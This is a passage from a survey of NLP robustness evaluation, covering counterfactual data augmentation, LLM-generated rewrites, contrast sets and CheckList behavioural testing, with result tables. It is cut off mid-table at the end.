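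Joshi and He confirmed this with training sets of equal size. On the "false is not true" test, accuracy was 57.5% after ordinary SNLI training and 49.6% after CAD. On real MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise, the scores were 63.3% and 55.7%. CAD probably lowered accuracy because negation is more strongly linked to contradiction in the rewrites. Neither kind of training did much to stop models from relying on word overlap, and both groups scored below 10% on the HANS pairs that break the overlap rule.

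Huang and colleagues concluded that crowdsourced rewrites had no obvious value as NLI training data, but still recommended them for test sets. Their results cover only NLI, so they do not contradict the gains on sentiment.

### How cheap an edit has to be

Edited examples could be worth collecting even if they help a model no more than new ones, provided they cost less. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, tested this on BoolQ. Crowdworkers changed up to four words of a question to reverse its answer, and tried to find versions on which an existing RoBERTa model had low confidence. Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers dropped any that were ambiguous. This expanded about 4,000 original questions into 17,000.

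Let a new question cost 1 unit and an edit cost r units. A group of c questions, consisting of one original and c − 1 edits, costs 1 + (c − 1)r. For groups of four and a budget of 1,500 units, this gives:

| Cost of an edit relative to a new question | Cost of a group | Groups | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 535 | 2,140 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 750 | 3,000 |

Without edits, the same budget buys 1,500 questions. Khashabi and colleagues trained a large version of RoBERTa on sets built with and without edits. When an edit cost at most 0.6 times as much as a new question, training on groups of questions and their edits gave better results for the same money. Accuracy was about 9% higher on 339 expert-edited BoolQ questions and 4.5% higher on 260 yes/no questions from another dataset, MultiRC, with no loss on ordinary BoolQ questions. When they instead fixed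 the total at 3,700 questions, the size of the groups made no difference on two of the three tests. Much of the advantage therefore came from being able to afford more questions, which fits what Huang and colleagues found when they compared equal amounts of data.

Whether rewriting is worthwhile in practice depends on the relative cost of edited and new examples, which is uncertain. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and assumed that a new one would typically cost $0.60, because they did not know what BoolQ had cost. Huang and colleagues cited evidence that, in NLI, workers take about as long to edit an example as to write one, in which case editing would be no cheaper. Labelled film reviews are free, so rewriting them is worthwhile only if a model learns more from each rewrite than from another original review.

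### A useful feature that editors leave alone

Joshi and He proposed an explanation for why CAD should work in theory but often disappoints. In one example, the premise is about a lady and her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". Both the verb and the number are robust features, meaning their relation to the label holds in any text. If editors always change the verb, the label changes while the number stays the same, so the training data imply that numbers don't matter.

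A small linear model makes this exact. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. There are two robust features, x₁ (the verb) and x₂ (the number), and one spurious feature, x₃, whose relation to the label may change in new data. In the original training data, each feature equals the label plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1:

xⱼ = y + noise, for j = 1, 2, 3

Least-squares regression gives the weights w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y). All three features have a covariance of 1 with the label, so each gets a weight of 1/4. Nothing in the data distinguishes the spurious feature from the other two.

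Now suppose an editor changes the label from y to −y. A complete edit shifts both x₁ and x₂ by −2y, which gives them the values typical of the new label, and leaves x₃ alone. In the originals, x₃ tends to have the same sign as the label. In the edits, it tends to have the opposite sign, because the label has changed and x₃ has not. Over the combined data the two cancel:

Cov(x₃, y) = ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0

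The covariance between x₃ and each robust feature cancels in the same way. The weights become 1/3, 1/3 and 0, so the spurious feature has no effect on the model's predictions, as intended.

If the editor changes only x₁, the same calculation applies to x₂. Its covariances with the label and with x₁ are both zero, so the weights become 1/2, 0 and 0. The model drops x₂, even though it is robust, because a robust feature that the editor leaves unchanged is indistinguishable from a spurious one in this data.

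How much this matters depends on what happens to the spurious feature in new data. In this example, the accuracy of each model works out as follows, in per cent:

| Training data | x₃ works as before | x₃ becomes pure noise | x₃ reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 95.8 | 87.6 | 71.8 |
| Originals plus edits of x₁ and x₂ | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| Originals plus edits of x₁ only | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

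Partial editing works better than no editing when the shortcut reverses, as it does in a test designed to expose it, but worse when the shortcut merely stops working. The second case may be more common in ordinary text from a new source. The same training data can therefore improve results on one kind of robustness test and worsen them on another.

Joshi and He proved a more general result for the case where the shortcut becomes noise and the robust and spurious features are equally strong overall. They measured error as the squared distance from the ideal model's output, and calculated that partial editing does worse than none if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the robust signal. However, their proof treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated at test time, although both depend on the label. Including that correlation lowers the threshold to 50%.

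### Experiments on the variety of edits

Joshi and He then looked for this effect in real data. They sorted the human edits by type, using grammatical rules, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs together with 700 edits of a single type. The baseline used 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns of this table show accuracy on test pairs made with each type of edit:

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed |
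|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by about 4 points but lowered it by 14 points on negation and 8 on quantities. Training on word replacements had a similar but milder effect. Training on phrase replacements did little to lower accuracy on other categories, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with them. The negation test had only 80 examples, so its scores are rough.

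The damage was much smaller when edits made up a smaller share of the training data. With 7,000 NLI examples, a tenth of them edits, training on one type of edit never lowered accuracy on another type by more than 1.5 points. On BoolQ, where 683 of 9,427 training questions were edits, training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five types tested. Enough ordinary examples evidently keep the untouched features useful.

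Joshi and He also found that accuracy on MNLI rose when they included more types of edit while keeping the training set at 1,400 pairs. At this size, a mixture of all the types beat ordinary SNLI pairs. Beyond about 2,000 examples the ordinary pairs did better, presumably because new pairs kept adding new kinds of evidence while new edits mostly repeated the old kinds. BERT scored slightly higher on MNLI with the full CAD set than with ordinary data (60.2% against 59.7%), but RoBERTa scored lower (70.0% against 73.8%).

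This may also explain why sentiment classifiers gained more than NLI models. Editors have many more places to make changes in a long review than in a one-sentence hypothesis. No study has tested this explanation directly by varying text length within the same task, so it remains a guess.

### Rewrites by language models

Language models can produce rewrites far more cheaply than crowdworkers, and possibly with more variety. In most systems, a model receives a text and a target label and makes a small edit. A classifier then checks whether the edited text gets the target label. The system discards failures or sends them back for another attempt, and may also filter out rewrites that are clumsy or too far from the original.

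Researchers usually report the label flip rate, which is the share of rewrites that change the classifier's prediction, and closeness to the original text. They often measure closeness as the cosine similarity between vectors representing the two texts, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Improving one measure tends to worsen the other, since a larger edit is more likely to change the prediction.

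Polyjuice (2021) used a fine-tuned GPT-2 to make edits of a chosen type, such as adding a negation. NeuroCounterfactuals (2022) allowed larger changes to film reviews to produce more varied results than minimal edits. DISCO (2023) had a large language model write many candidate examples for NLI and used a model trained on the task to filter them. The examples that passed the filter became part of the training data for a smaller model.

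The iFlip system adds feedback to this loop. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) used open models with 7, 32 and 70 billion parameters as editors. When a rewrite fails to change the classifier's prediction, the editor tries again using the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced the prediction, or written criticism from a language model. The loop stops at the first success because the team found that further attempts sometimes undid a successful edit. On IMDb, iFlip changed the prediction for at least 96% of reviews. On SNLI, editing the premise succeeded for only 44% to 66% of pairs, because the editor has to change the logical relation between two sentences rather than just the tone.

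A sentence can also express several opinions, which makes a correct edit harder. In "The battery is excellent, but the screen is dull", reversing the opinion of the battery should leave the opinion of the screen unchanged. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, built a system that rewrites only the words about the chosen feature. It then checks that the target opinion changes, that the others stay the same, and that the result is close in meaning to the original, lightly edited, fluent and free of contradictions. It kept 69% of its candidate rewrites. Without the check on other opinions, the system changed the target opinion slightly more often, but the share of other opinions that stayed the same fell from 91% to 70%.

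### What the generated rewrites added

Wang and colleagues also used iFlip's rewrites as training data. This table shows accuracy on ordinary test examples and on the human-edited ones from the original CAD study. The SNLI columns are for rewritten hypotheses, and the 7-billion-parameter model produced the iFlip rewrites:

| Rewrites added to the training data | IMDb, ordinary | IMDb, human-edited | SNLI, ordinary | SNLI, human-edited |
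|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 50.1 | 40.9 | 33.9 |
| Human rewrites | 92.7 | 91.3 | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| iFlip with confidence as the hint | 87.9 | 71.1 | 44.1 | 36.9 |
| iFlip with influential words as the hint (one of four methods) | 93.1 | 90.1 | 39.4 | 36.0 |

On film reviews, the best generated rewrites did about as well as human ones. On SNLI, human rewrites were ahead by at least 14 points on ordinary pairs and at least 20 on edited ones, so Wang and colleagues are right to call the human advantage marginal only for the film reviews. Every version of iFlip slightly lowered accuracy on both kinds of SNLI test when it edited premises instead of hypotheses.

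The IMDb gains in this experiment may be smaller than they look, for two reasons. The starting classifier was weak, scoring no better than guessing on edited reviews and not far above guessing on SNLI. The augmented training sets were also larger than the baseline's, because they added rewrites to the same originals. The experiment therefore shows that adding rewrites helps, as Huang and colleagues had also found, but not that rewrites help more than an equal number of new reviews.

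Rafiuddin and colleagues reported a smaller gain from a higher baseline. Training on their rewrites raised accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4% on ordinary product reviews and from 62.8% to 74.6% on counterfactual pairs. The same system apparently produced the test pairs and the training rewrites, so part of the 11.8-point gain may come from the model learning that system's style.

Results in other languages were mixed. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, used three open models to generate rewrites in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili, then used the rewrites to train a multilingual version of BERT. With training data in all six languages, rewrites from the 70-billion-parameter model raised NLI accuracy by 2.4 points in English and 2.6 in Spanish, but lowered it by 3.8 in Swahili. On topic classification, the changes across models and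 languages ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 8. When they trained BERT on English data and added rewrites in the other languages, accuracy in those languages mostly fell.

### Labels that only a classifier has checked

The main weakness of generated rewrites is how they are checked. The label flip rate counts a rewrite as successful when a classifier changes its prediction, but for training data the correct label must change. If the classifier has learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews, an editor can change its prediction by turning a dull horror film into a dull romance. The system will then label the new text positive, although the opinion is still negative. Training on such examples would strengthen the shortcut that CAD is meant to remove. Feedback that points the editor to the classifier's most influential words could make these errors more likely.

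This was a practical problem in the multilingual study. When the models wrote directly in the target language, their topic-classification rewrites changed the classifier's prediction in 73% to 92% of cases but often left the correct topic unchanged. Wang and colleagues blamed the resulting wrong labels for some of the losses in accuracy. They also found rewrites that copied the original (about 7% of the topic examples and 2% of the NLI examples), switched to the wrong language, contradicted themselves, or added a "not" that did not produce the intended label. Removing the copies and the wrong-language texts improved the trained classifiers overall, though the improvement varied by language.

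A stricter filter helps only as far as it is accurate. Rafiuddin and colleagues' system rejects phrases such as "poor and smooth", which describe the same trackpad as both bad and good. An outside evaluator still found contradictions in 4.6% of the rewrites that passed. Even the human checks in the original CAD study let through some debatable labels.

### Evidence from larger models

Nearly all of these results come from classifiers roughly the size of BERT or RoBERTa. Large language models are mostly used to write the rewrites, rather than being trained on them. Joshi and He's comparison suggests that the benefit may shrink as pretraining improves, since CAD slightly helped BERT and hurt RoBERTa. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are far smaller than the models in wide use today.

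Some recent work trains generative models on rewrites. *MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to edit a text so that their own prediction would change. It aimed to explain the models' predictions and mainly measured whether the prediction changed and how small the edit was, so its results provide little evidence about robustness.

Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *COFFEQA*, come closer to the original aim. They trained small models from the T5 and Qwen2.5 families to imitate a larger model that answers questions about a passage. For each training question, GPT-4o-mini edited the passage so that it supported a different answer. They kept an edit only if the larger model gave the new answer and relied on the changed passage to do so. This check guards against the model answering from memory and ignoring the text, which is a separate risk from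 a wrong label. With 32 pairs of original and edited passages, the T5 models' exact-match score on TriviaQA was 8.8 percentage points higher than that of models trained only on unedited examples with the same budget. Thirty-two pairs is well within the range where Joshi and He had found rewrites most useful.

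## Contrast sets around individual test examples

Huang and colleagues doubted that rewrites were worth collecting for training but recommended them for testing. Matt Gardner and 25 other researchers had already described this use in detail in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). They proposed that a dataset's creators take some of its test examples and write a few small variations on each, most of which change the correct answer. These variations form a contrast set. A model passes only if it gets the original and every variation right.

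### Gaps in the data

Contrast sets are a response to what annotators leave out of a dataset. SNLI's crowdworkers, for instance, almost never used the word "cat" in entailment pairs. Gardner's team call these omissions systematic gaps, and the test set has the same gaps as the training set.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" illustrates the need for contrast sets with points on a plane, where each point is a possible input and its colour is the correct label. The decision boundary between the colours is a winding line. If annotators only supply points from certain regions, a much simpler line can separate them all. An i.i.d. test set comes from the same regions, so the simple line classifies those points correctly too. Filling every gap would take far too many examples. But if someone picks one test point and labels a few others close to it, the simple line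 will often put some of them on the wrong side.

The formal definitions follow the picture. Let x be a test example, called the pivot, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between x and another input x′ whose correct label is y′. The local decision boundary around x is the set of all labelled inputs within some small distance ε:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

A contrast set C(x) is any sample of labelled inputs (x′, y′) close to a test example x, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the label of x. Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original.

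The definition is less exact in practice than its notation suggests. No one has a good formula for the distance between two texts, so Gardner's team left both d and the choice of sample to experts, who decide what counts as a small change.

### Why experts write the edits without a model

An edit in a contrast set normally changes the correct answer, to test whether the model's answer changes with it. This makes contrast sets close to the opposite of adversarial examples, which leave the correct answer unchanged.

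The other difference is that the editors work without looking at a model's output. If they kept only the edits that, say, BERT got wrong, the test would be a collection of BERT's particular weaknesses. Gardner's team thought it acceptable to run a model on a few early edits to see which phenomena were worth the effort, but not while writing the test itself.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" advises against using crowdworkers, who edited the film reviews in the original CAD study, because it is hard to explain to an outsider exactly which skills a dataset is meant to test. It also advises against automating the edits. A program that changes the correct answer must determine the new one, which usually requires a system that can already do the task.

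Language models have since made automatic editing feasible, but the edited examples may not be good tests. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) reports that classifiers often scored higher on contrast sets written by GPT-4o than on the original test sets, so those edits may have been too easy. It suggests using generated sets to find a model's weak spots, then having people write harder examples that target them.

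### Building the sets

Gardner's team made contrast sets for ten existing datasets. In most cases the editors had created the dataset themselves. These are some of their edits:

| Dataset | Original | Edit | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Does the president live in the White House? | Did George Washington live in the White House? | yes → no |
| MATRES | She followed a normal progression *once* she was picked as an astronaut. | She followed a normal progression *before* she was picked as an astronaut. | "picked" comes first → "followed" comes first |
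| PERSPECTRUM | Should we live in space? | Should we drop the ambition to live in space? | the same argument is for → against |

Contrast set editors list the phenomena a dataset is supposed to test, draw examples from the test set, and edit them according to the list. DROP, for instance, tests arithmetic and counting over Wikipedia paragraphs about football games, wars and censuses. Its crowdworkers wrote questions with predictable patterns. The most common answer to "How many...?" is 2, and questions about the order of events tend to follow the order of the paragraph. The editors added a step of reasoning to the question, inverted part of its meaning ("shortest" became "longest"), or changed the order of events by swapping them in the question, in the passage or in their dates. They wrote 947 edits in about 16 hours, or roughly one a minute.

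In NLVR2, a model receives two photographs and classifies a sentence about them as true or false. Some edits changed the sentence, for example from "twice the number of dogs" to "three times the number of dogs", which took about thirty seconds. Others replaced one photograph with a similar one from the web, which took about two minutes.

The slowest edits were for parsing, the task of determining which words in a sentence depend on which. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" belongs to "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to "spaghetti". The editor looked for real sentences with this ambiguity and changed the noun phrase after the preposition, so that "They demanded talks with local US commanders" became "They demanded talks with great urgency". Few sentences still sound natural after such a change, and the editor had to redo part of the grammatical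 annotation each time. Each edit took 10 to 15 minutes, and the set contains 150 of them.

For most of the other datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples would take 17 to 50 hours, a small fraction of the work of building a dataset. Film reviews took longer, about seven minutes each, with three people spending about 70 hours on 588 of them.

### Scores on the ten datasets

For each dataset, Gardner's team then tested a model that was at or near the state of the art at the time, usually a fine-tuned BERT or one of its successors. None of the models had been trained on contrast sets.

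| Dataset | Task | Edits per original | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 1.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| English parsing | What does a prepositional phrase attach to? | 1 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
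| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 1 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Arithmetic and counting over a paragraph | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions that depend on what a pronoun refers to | 1.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a described cause and effect to a new situation | 1 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a paragraph | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
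| MC-TACO | How long, how often or when things usually happen | 1 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Scores fell on all ten datasets, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The rows are hard to compare. DROP and Quoref use F1, which gives partial credit, while ROPES and MC-TACO require an exact match. Consistency is also harder to achieve in larger sets. A model that gets 80% of items right, with unrelated errors, will pass 64% of sets with two members but only 33% of sets with five.

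The edited examples might simply be harder. To check, members of the team took four of the tests themselves, on at least 100 originals per dataset and one edit of each, leaving out anyone who had written the edits:

| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | Model, original | Model, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 84.2 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
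| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 70.5 | 55.4 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 47.7 | 32.5 |

The original tests in the first two rows were nearly saturated, with the models scoring within about a point of the humans. On the edited versions, the models trailed the humans by roughly 10 points on IMDb and 5 on PERSPECTRUM.

The Quoref result is less clear. People scored 6.8 points lower on the edits than on the originals, nearly half of the model's 15.1-point drop, although Gardner's team describe human performance on the two sets as comparable. Some of the model's drop probably comes from questions that are harder or badly labelled.

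No one did this check for DROP or MC-TACO, the two datasets with the largest drops, but there is some indirect evidence for DROP. When the team sorted 100 of the edits by type, the model scored highest on questions with extra reasoning steps (67.5) and lowest on those that rearranged the events (47.3). If added difficulty were the main cause of the drop, the questions with extra steps should have had the lowest score. The low score on rearranged events suggests instead that the model had learned to rely on the order of the paragraph.

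### What consistency adds to accuracy

Part of the large drop in the consistency column is automatic, because any imperfect model does worse when it has to be right twice. Suppose each set has one original and one edit, and a model gets a share a of the originals and a share b of the edits right. If its errors on the two are independent, it will get both right in a × b of the sets. Consistency is lowest, at a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative), when the errors overlap as little as possible, and highest, at the smaller of a and b, when they overlap as much as possible.

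Three of the ten datasets have one edit per original and essentially two possible answers, which makes them easy to compare. In per cent:

| Dataset | Lowest possible | Independent errors | Highest possible | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 78.0 | 79.0 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 76.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Parsing | 10.7 | 29.8 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

On IMDb, the consistency of 77.8% is about what independent errors would produce. Independent errors would give a figure only a point above the lowest possible one, so the result can't show whether the errors were independent or overlapped as little as possible. The 77.8% is actually slightly below the minimum, so the 93.8% may come from a slightly different set of reviews, since the paper never states that it is for the same 488. The result does count against the idea that BERT failed on a few reviews that were difficult in both versions,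 because that would have pushed consistency up towards 84%.

For IMDb and PERSPECTRUM, then, consistency adds little to the two accuracies. A fair comparison would use human consistency, which the team did not report. If people's errors on the two versions of an IMDb example were independent, they would get both right about 89% of the time, not 94%.

Parsing is different. The appendix confirms that the 64.7% is the parser's accuracy on the original versions of the edited sentences, so the percentages can be turned back into counts:

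| | Edited sentence right | Edited sentence wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence right | 26 | 71 |
| Original sentence wrong | 43 | 10 |

If errors on the two versions were independent, about 45 sentences would fall in the top left cell and 29 in the bottom right. Instead, the parser got exactly one version right in 114 of 150 pairs. Each sentence has only two reasonable attachments, and the correct one differs between versions, so getting exactly one right nearly always means giving the same answer twice. In the example, the parser would always link "with" to "demanded", or always to "talks", whatever came next. Gardner's team wrote that the parser was "almost always" unable to change its attachment. The counts suggest this happened about three quarters of the time, which is still remarkable for a parser that scored 95.7% on the Penn Treebank, a standard test.

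Neither accuracy score alone would have shown this. A parser that scores 46% on the edited sentences might be guessing, in which case it would get both versions right about a quarter of the time, or it might be ignoring the edited words, in which case it would never get both right. Consistency distinguishes these two cases, most clearly when accuracy is well below 100%.

### Failure is informative and success is not

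Gardner's team say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. If a model fails on an edit, its decision boundary is wrong near that example, but a model that passes every edit may still fail on one that no one thought to write, as is also true of ordinary test sets. Expert edits therefore give an upper bound on how well a model has learned the task near a test example.

The team drew its original examples from ordinary test sets and supplied no contrast sets for training, to keep the bound reasonably tight. A model trained on contrast sets can learn traces of the editors' habits, such as the single-word clues that remained in the expert-edited IMDb reviews.

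Contrast sets also depend on which phenomena their author chooses to test. An expert can say what DROP or a parsing dataset is meant to test, but BoolQ's questions came from Google searches, and the team concedes that they have no clear set of intended phenomena. Its editors therefore changed adjectives, entities and events as they saw fit, and another group could have produced a different test with different scores. The BoolQ result is also imprecise, because 59% consistency over only 70 sets has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

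The team recommended publishing contrast sets together with a new dataset. By the time someone writes them for an old one, the mistakes of current models are well known, and this knowledge may influence the edits even if the writer doesn't consult a model. The team wrote all ten of its own sets after the original datasets were released, so the drops in performance could be larger than neutral edits would have produced, though there is no way to tell by how much.

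### Results from larger language models

Contrast sets can saturate too. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters and tested them on many older robustness sets. The best sentiment classifier correctly classified 95.7% of the expert-edited IMDb reviews, up from BERT's 84.2% and slightly above the human score. That was within 0.3 points of its accuracy on its ordinary test set, so these edits no longer expose much weakness. On the BoolQ edits, the best score rose only from 71.1% to 79.3%, about 10 points below the same model's score on ordinary questions.

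They also measured the consistency of Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on a wide range of tasks phrased as instructions. Each prompt included eight worked examples. Consistency was well above the 2020 results on IMDb, ROPES, Quoref and MC-TACO, but still low on all of these except IMDb. It had not clearly improved on BoolQ and DROP, even though Flan-T5 did better than the older models on the ordinary versions of nearly all the tasks. Asking the model to write out its reasoning did not raise consistency on any dataset. Two newer models, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, were less consistent than Flan-T5 on average.

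Flan-T5 had some advantage on these sets because its training included the ordinary training data for all of them except CondaQA, a newer dataset about negation that Gupta and colleagues added to the comparison. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), crowdworkers edited CondaQA's passages, for instance by removing the negation, and a model has to answer the same question correctly for every version. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) still uses CondaQA to test large language models without task-specific training.

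Automatic editing is less difficult for logic puzzles, because a theorem prover can calculate the new answer. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, started from problems already translated into symbols, changed one operator at a time (for example, replacing "or" with "and", or deleting "not"), and used a solver to check whether the answer had changed. A language model then translated the edited statement back into English. They tested seven open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

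On FOLIO, a dataset of first-order logic problems, edits that kept the answer changed accuracy by at most 6 points in either direction, while edits that changed the answer lowered accuracy by 5 to 29 points. The largest model, Gemma 3 27B, gained 3.6 points on the first kind of edit and lost 23.3 on the second. The comparison helps control for effects of translation, since both kinds of edit went through the same one, but the problems with new answers may also have been harder. After an edit that changed the answer, the models still gave the old one 16% to 42% of the time, which is consistent with either a shortcut or a memorised answer. But Qwen3-4B gave the old answer only 16% of the time and still lost 22.7 points, so many of its errors must have had some other cause. On a second dataset, of puzzles about putting objects in order, the changes were smaller, from a gain of 3 points to a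 loss of 13.

Commercial models did much better on simpler questions. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 short logic questions from templates and gave each one four rewrites. One of the four normally reverses the answer ("Is the ground wet?" becomes "Is the ground not wet?"). Most of the others keep it. They ran the tests in April 2026, with the GPT-5.4 models set to answer without extended reasoning:

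| Model | Original | Negated question | Double negation | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 94.6 | 84.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 93.1 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 98.6 | 96.0 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 99.1 | 98.0 | 96.9 |

These models score almost the same on the original questions, but the share of complete sets they get right ranges from 60% to 97%. The edit most like Gardner's, which reverses the answer, caused little trouble. Every model did worse on double negation, which keeps the answer the same but makes the wording convoluted ("Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?"). The 2020 parser failed to change its answer when an edit required it, whereas these models more often changed answers that should have stayed the same. People might also stumble over such sentences, but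 Gu and Chen did not test human readers.

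## Behavioural checklists borrowed from software testing

Unlike a contrast set, which starts from an existing test example, a behavioural checklist starts from a skill, such as understanding "not", and tests it with many short inputs written for that purpose. Software engineers have long tested programs this way, checking outputs against expected results without examining the program's internal workings. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the approach to language models in *Beyond Accuracy* and released a tool for it called CheckList.

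### Capabilities and test types

A CheckList user fills in a table. Its rows are capabilities that most language tasks require. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten to start with: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and antonyms), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. The columns are three types of test, shown here for a model that judges the sentiment of tweets to airlines:

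| Type | What the tester does | Example | When the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes a simple input with a known label | "The food is not poor." | It answers "negative" |
| Invariance | Makes a change that should not matter | Replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" | Its label changes and the probability shifts by more than 0.1 |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change with a predictable effect | Adds "You are lame." | The sentiment becomes more positive by over 0.1 |

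A model fails an invariance test only if its predicted label changes and the probability shifts by more than a set amount. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction by BERT or RoBERTa as neutral when the probability of "positive" was between 1/3 and 2/3. If a new city name lowers that probability from 0.69 to 0.64, the label changes from positive to neutral, but the model passes because the shift is only 0.05. It also passes if the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.70, because the label stays positive. It fails if the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.60, because the label changes and the shift is large enough. The rule therefore filters out tiny shifts near a boundary, but it also misses some large losses of confidence.

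Invariance and directional tests need no labelled data because they compare two of the model's own answers. If a tweet about Cuba gets one label and the same tweet about Canada gets another, at least one label is wrong, whatever the tweet's true sentiment. Ribeiro and colleagues could therefore use a collection of unlabelled tweets. They took the idea from metamorphic testing, which engineers use when they don't know a program's correct output but do know how two outputs should be related. However, a model can be wrong both times and still pass, and one that labels every tweet negative will pass every invariance test.

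### Expanding a template

Testers can write cases one at a time, but a template produces many at once. One of CheckList's templates is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." With two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two verbs ("love" and "like") and three nouns ("food", "flight" and "service"), it produces 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cases:

| Food | Flight | Service |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't love the food. | I didn't love the flight. | I didn't love the service. |
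| I didn't like the food. | I didn't like the flight. | I didn't like the service. |
| I can't say I love the food. | I can't say I love the flight. | I can't say I love the service. |
| I can't say I like the food. | I can't say I like the flight. | I can't say I like the service. |

The expected label is "negative" for all twelve. A fourth noun would add four cases, and lists of ten words each would give 1,000 in total. CheckList helps fill the lists by using RoBERTa to suggest words for a gap. For "I really {mask} the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", among others, and the tester sorts them into positive, negative and neutral. Google's sentiment service failed 76.4% of a larger set of cases from the negation template.

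### Failures behind high benchmark scores

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, and got similar results the following April. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on the film reviews in SST-2, where the two scored 92.7% and 94.8%. The table gives failure rates in per cent:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
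|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Change a location | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
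| Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "The company is Australian." (neutral) | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |

The commercial services failed nearly every sentence with the negation at the end. RoBERTa failed only 7.2% of them, so a model of the time could handle most of them. BERT and RoBERTa also did better than all three services on almost every test that didn't require a "neutral" answer, although both models had been trained on film reviews and the services listed social media among their uses.

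The services passed a simple fairness test, labelling sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral every time. BERT labelled them negative whenever the adjective was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight".

On QQP, the Quora duplicate-question task, BERT and RoBERTa scored 91.1% and 91.3%, well above the 80.4% that Nangia and Bowman had recorded for crowdworkers. Both still failed many simple tests:

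| Questions | Duplicates? | BERT failures (%) | RoBERTa failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
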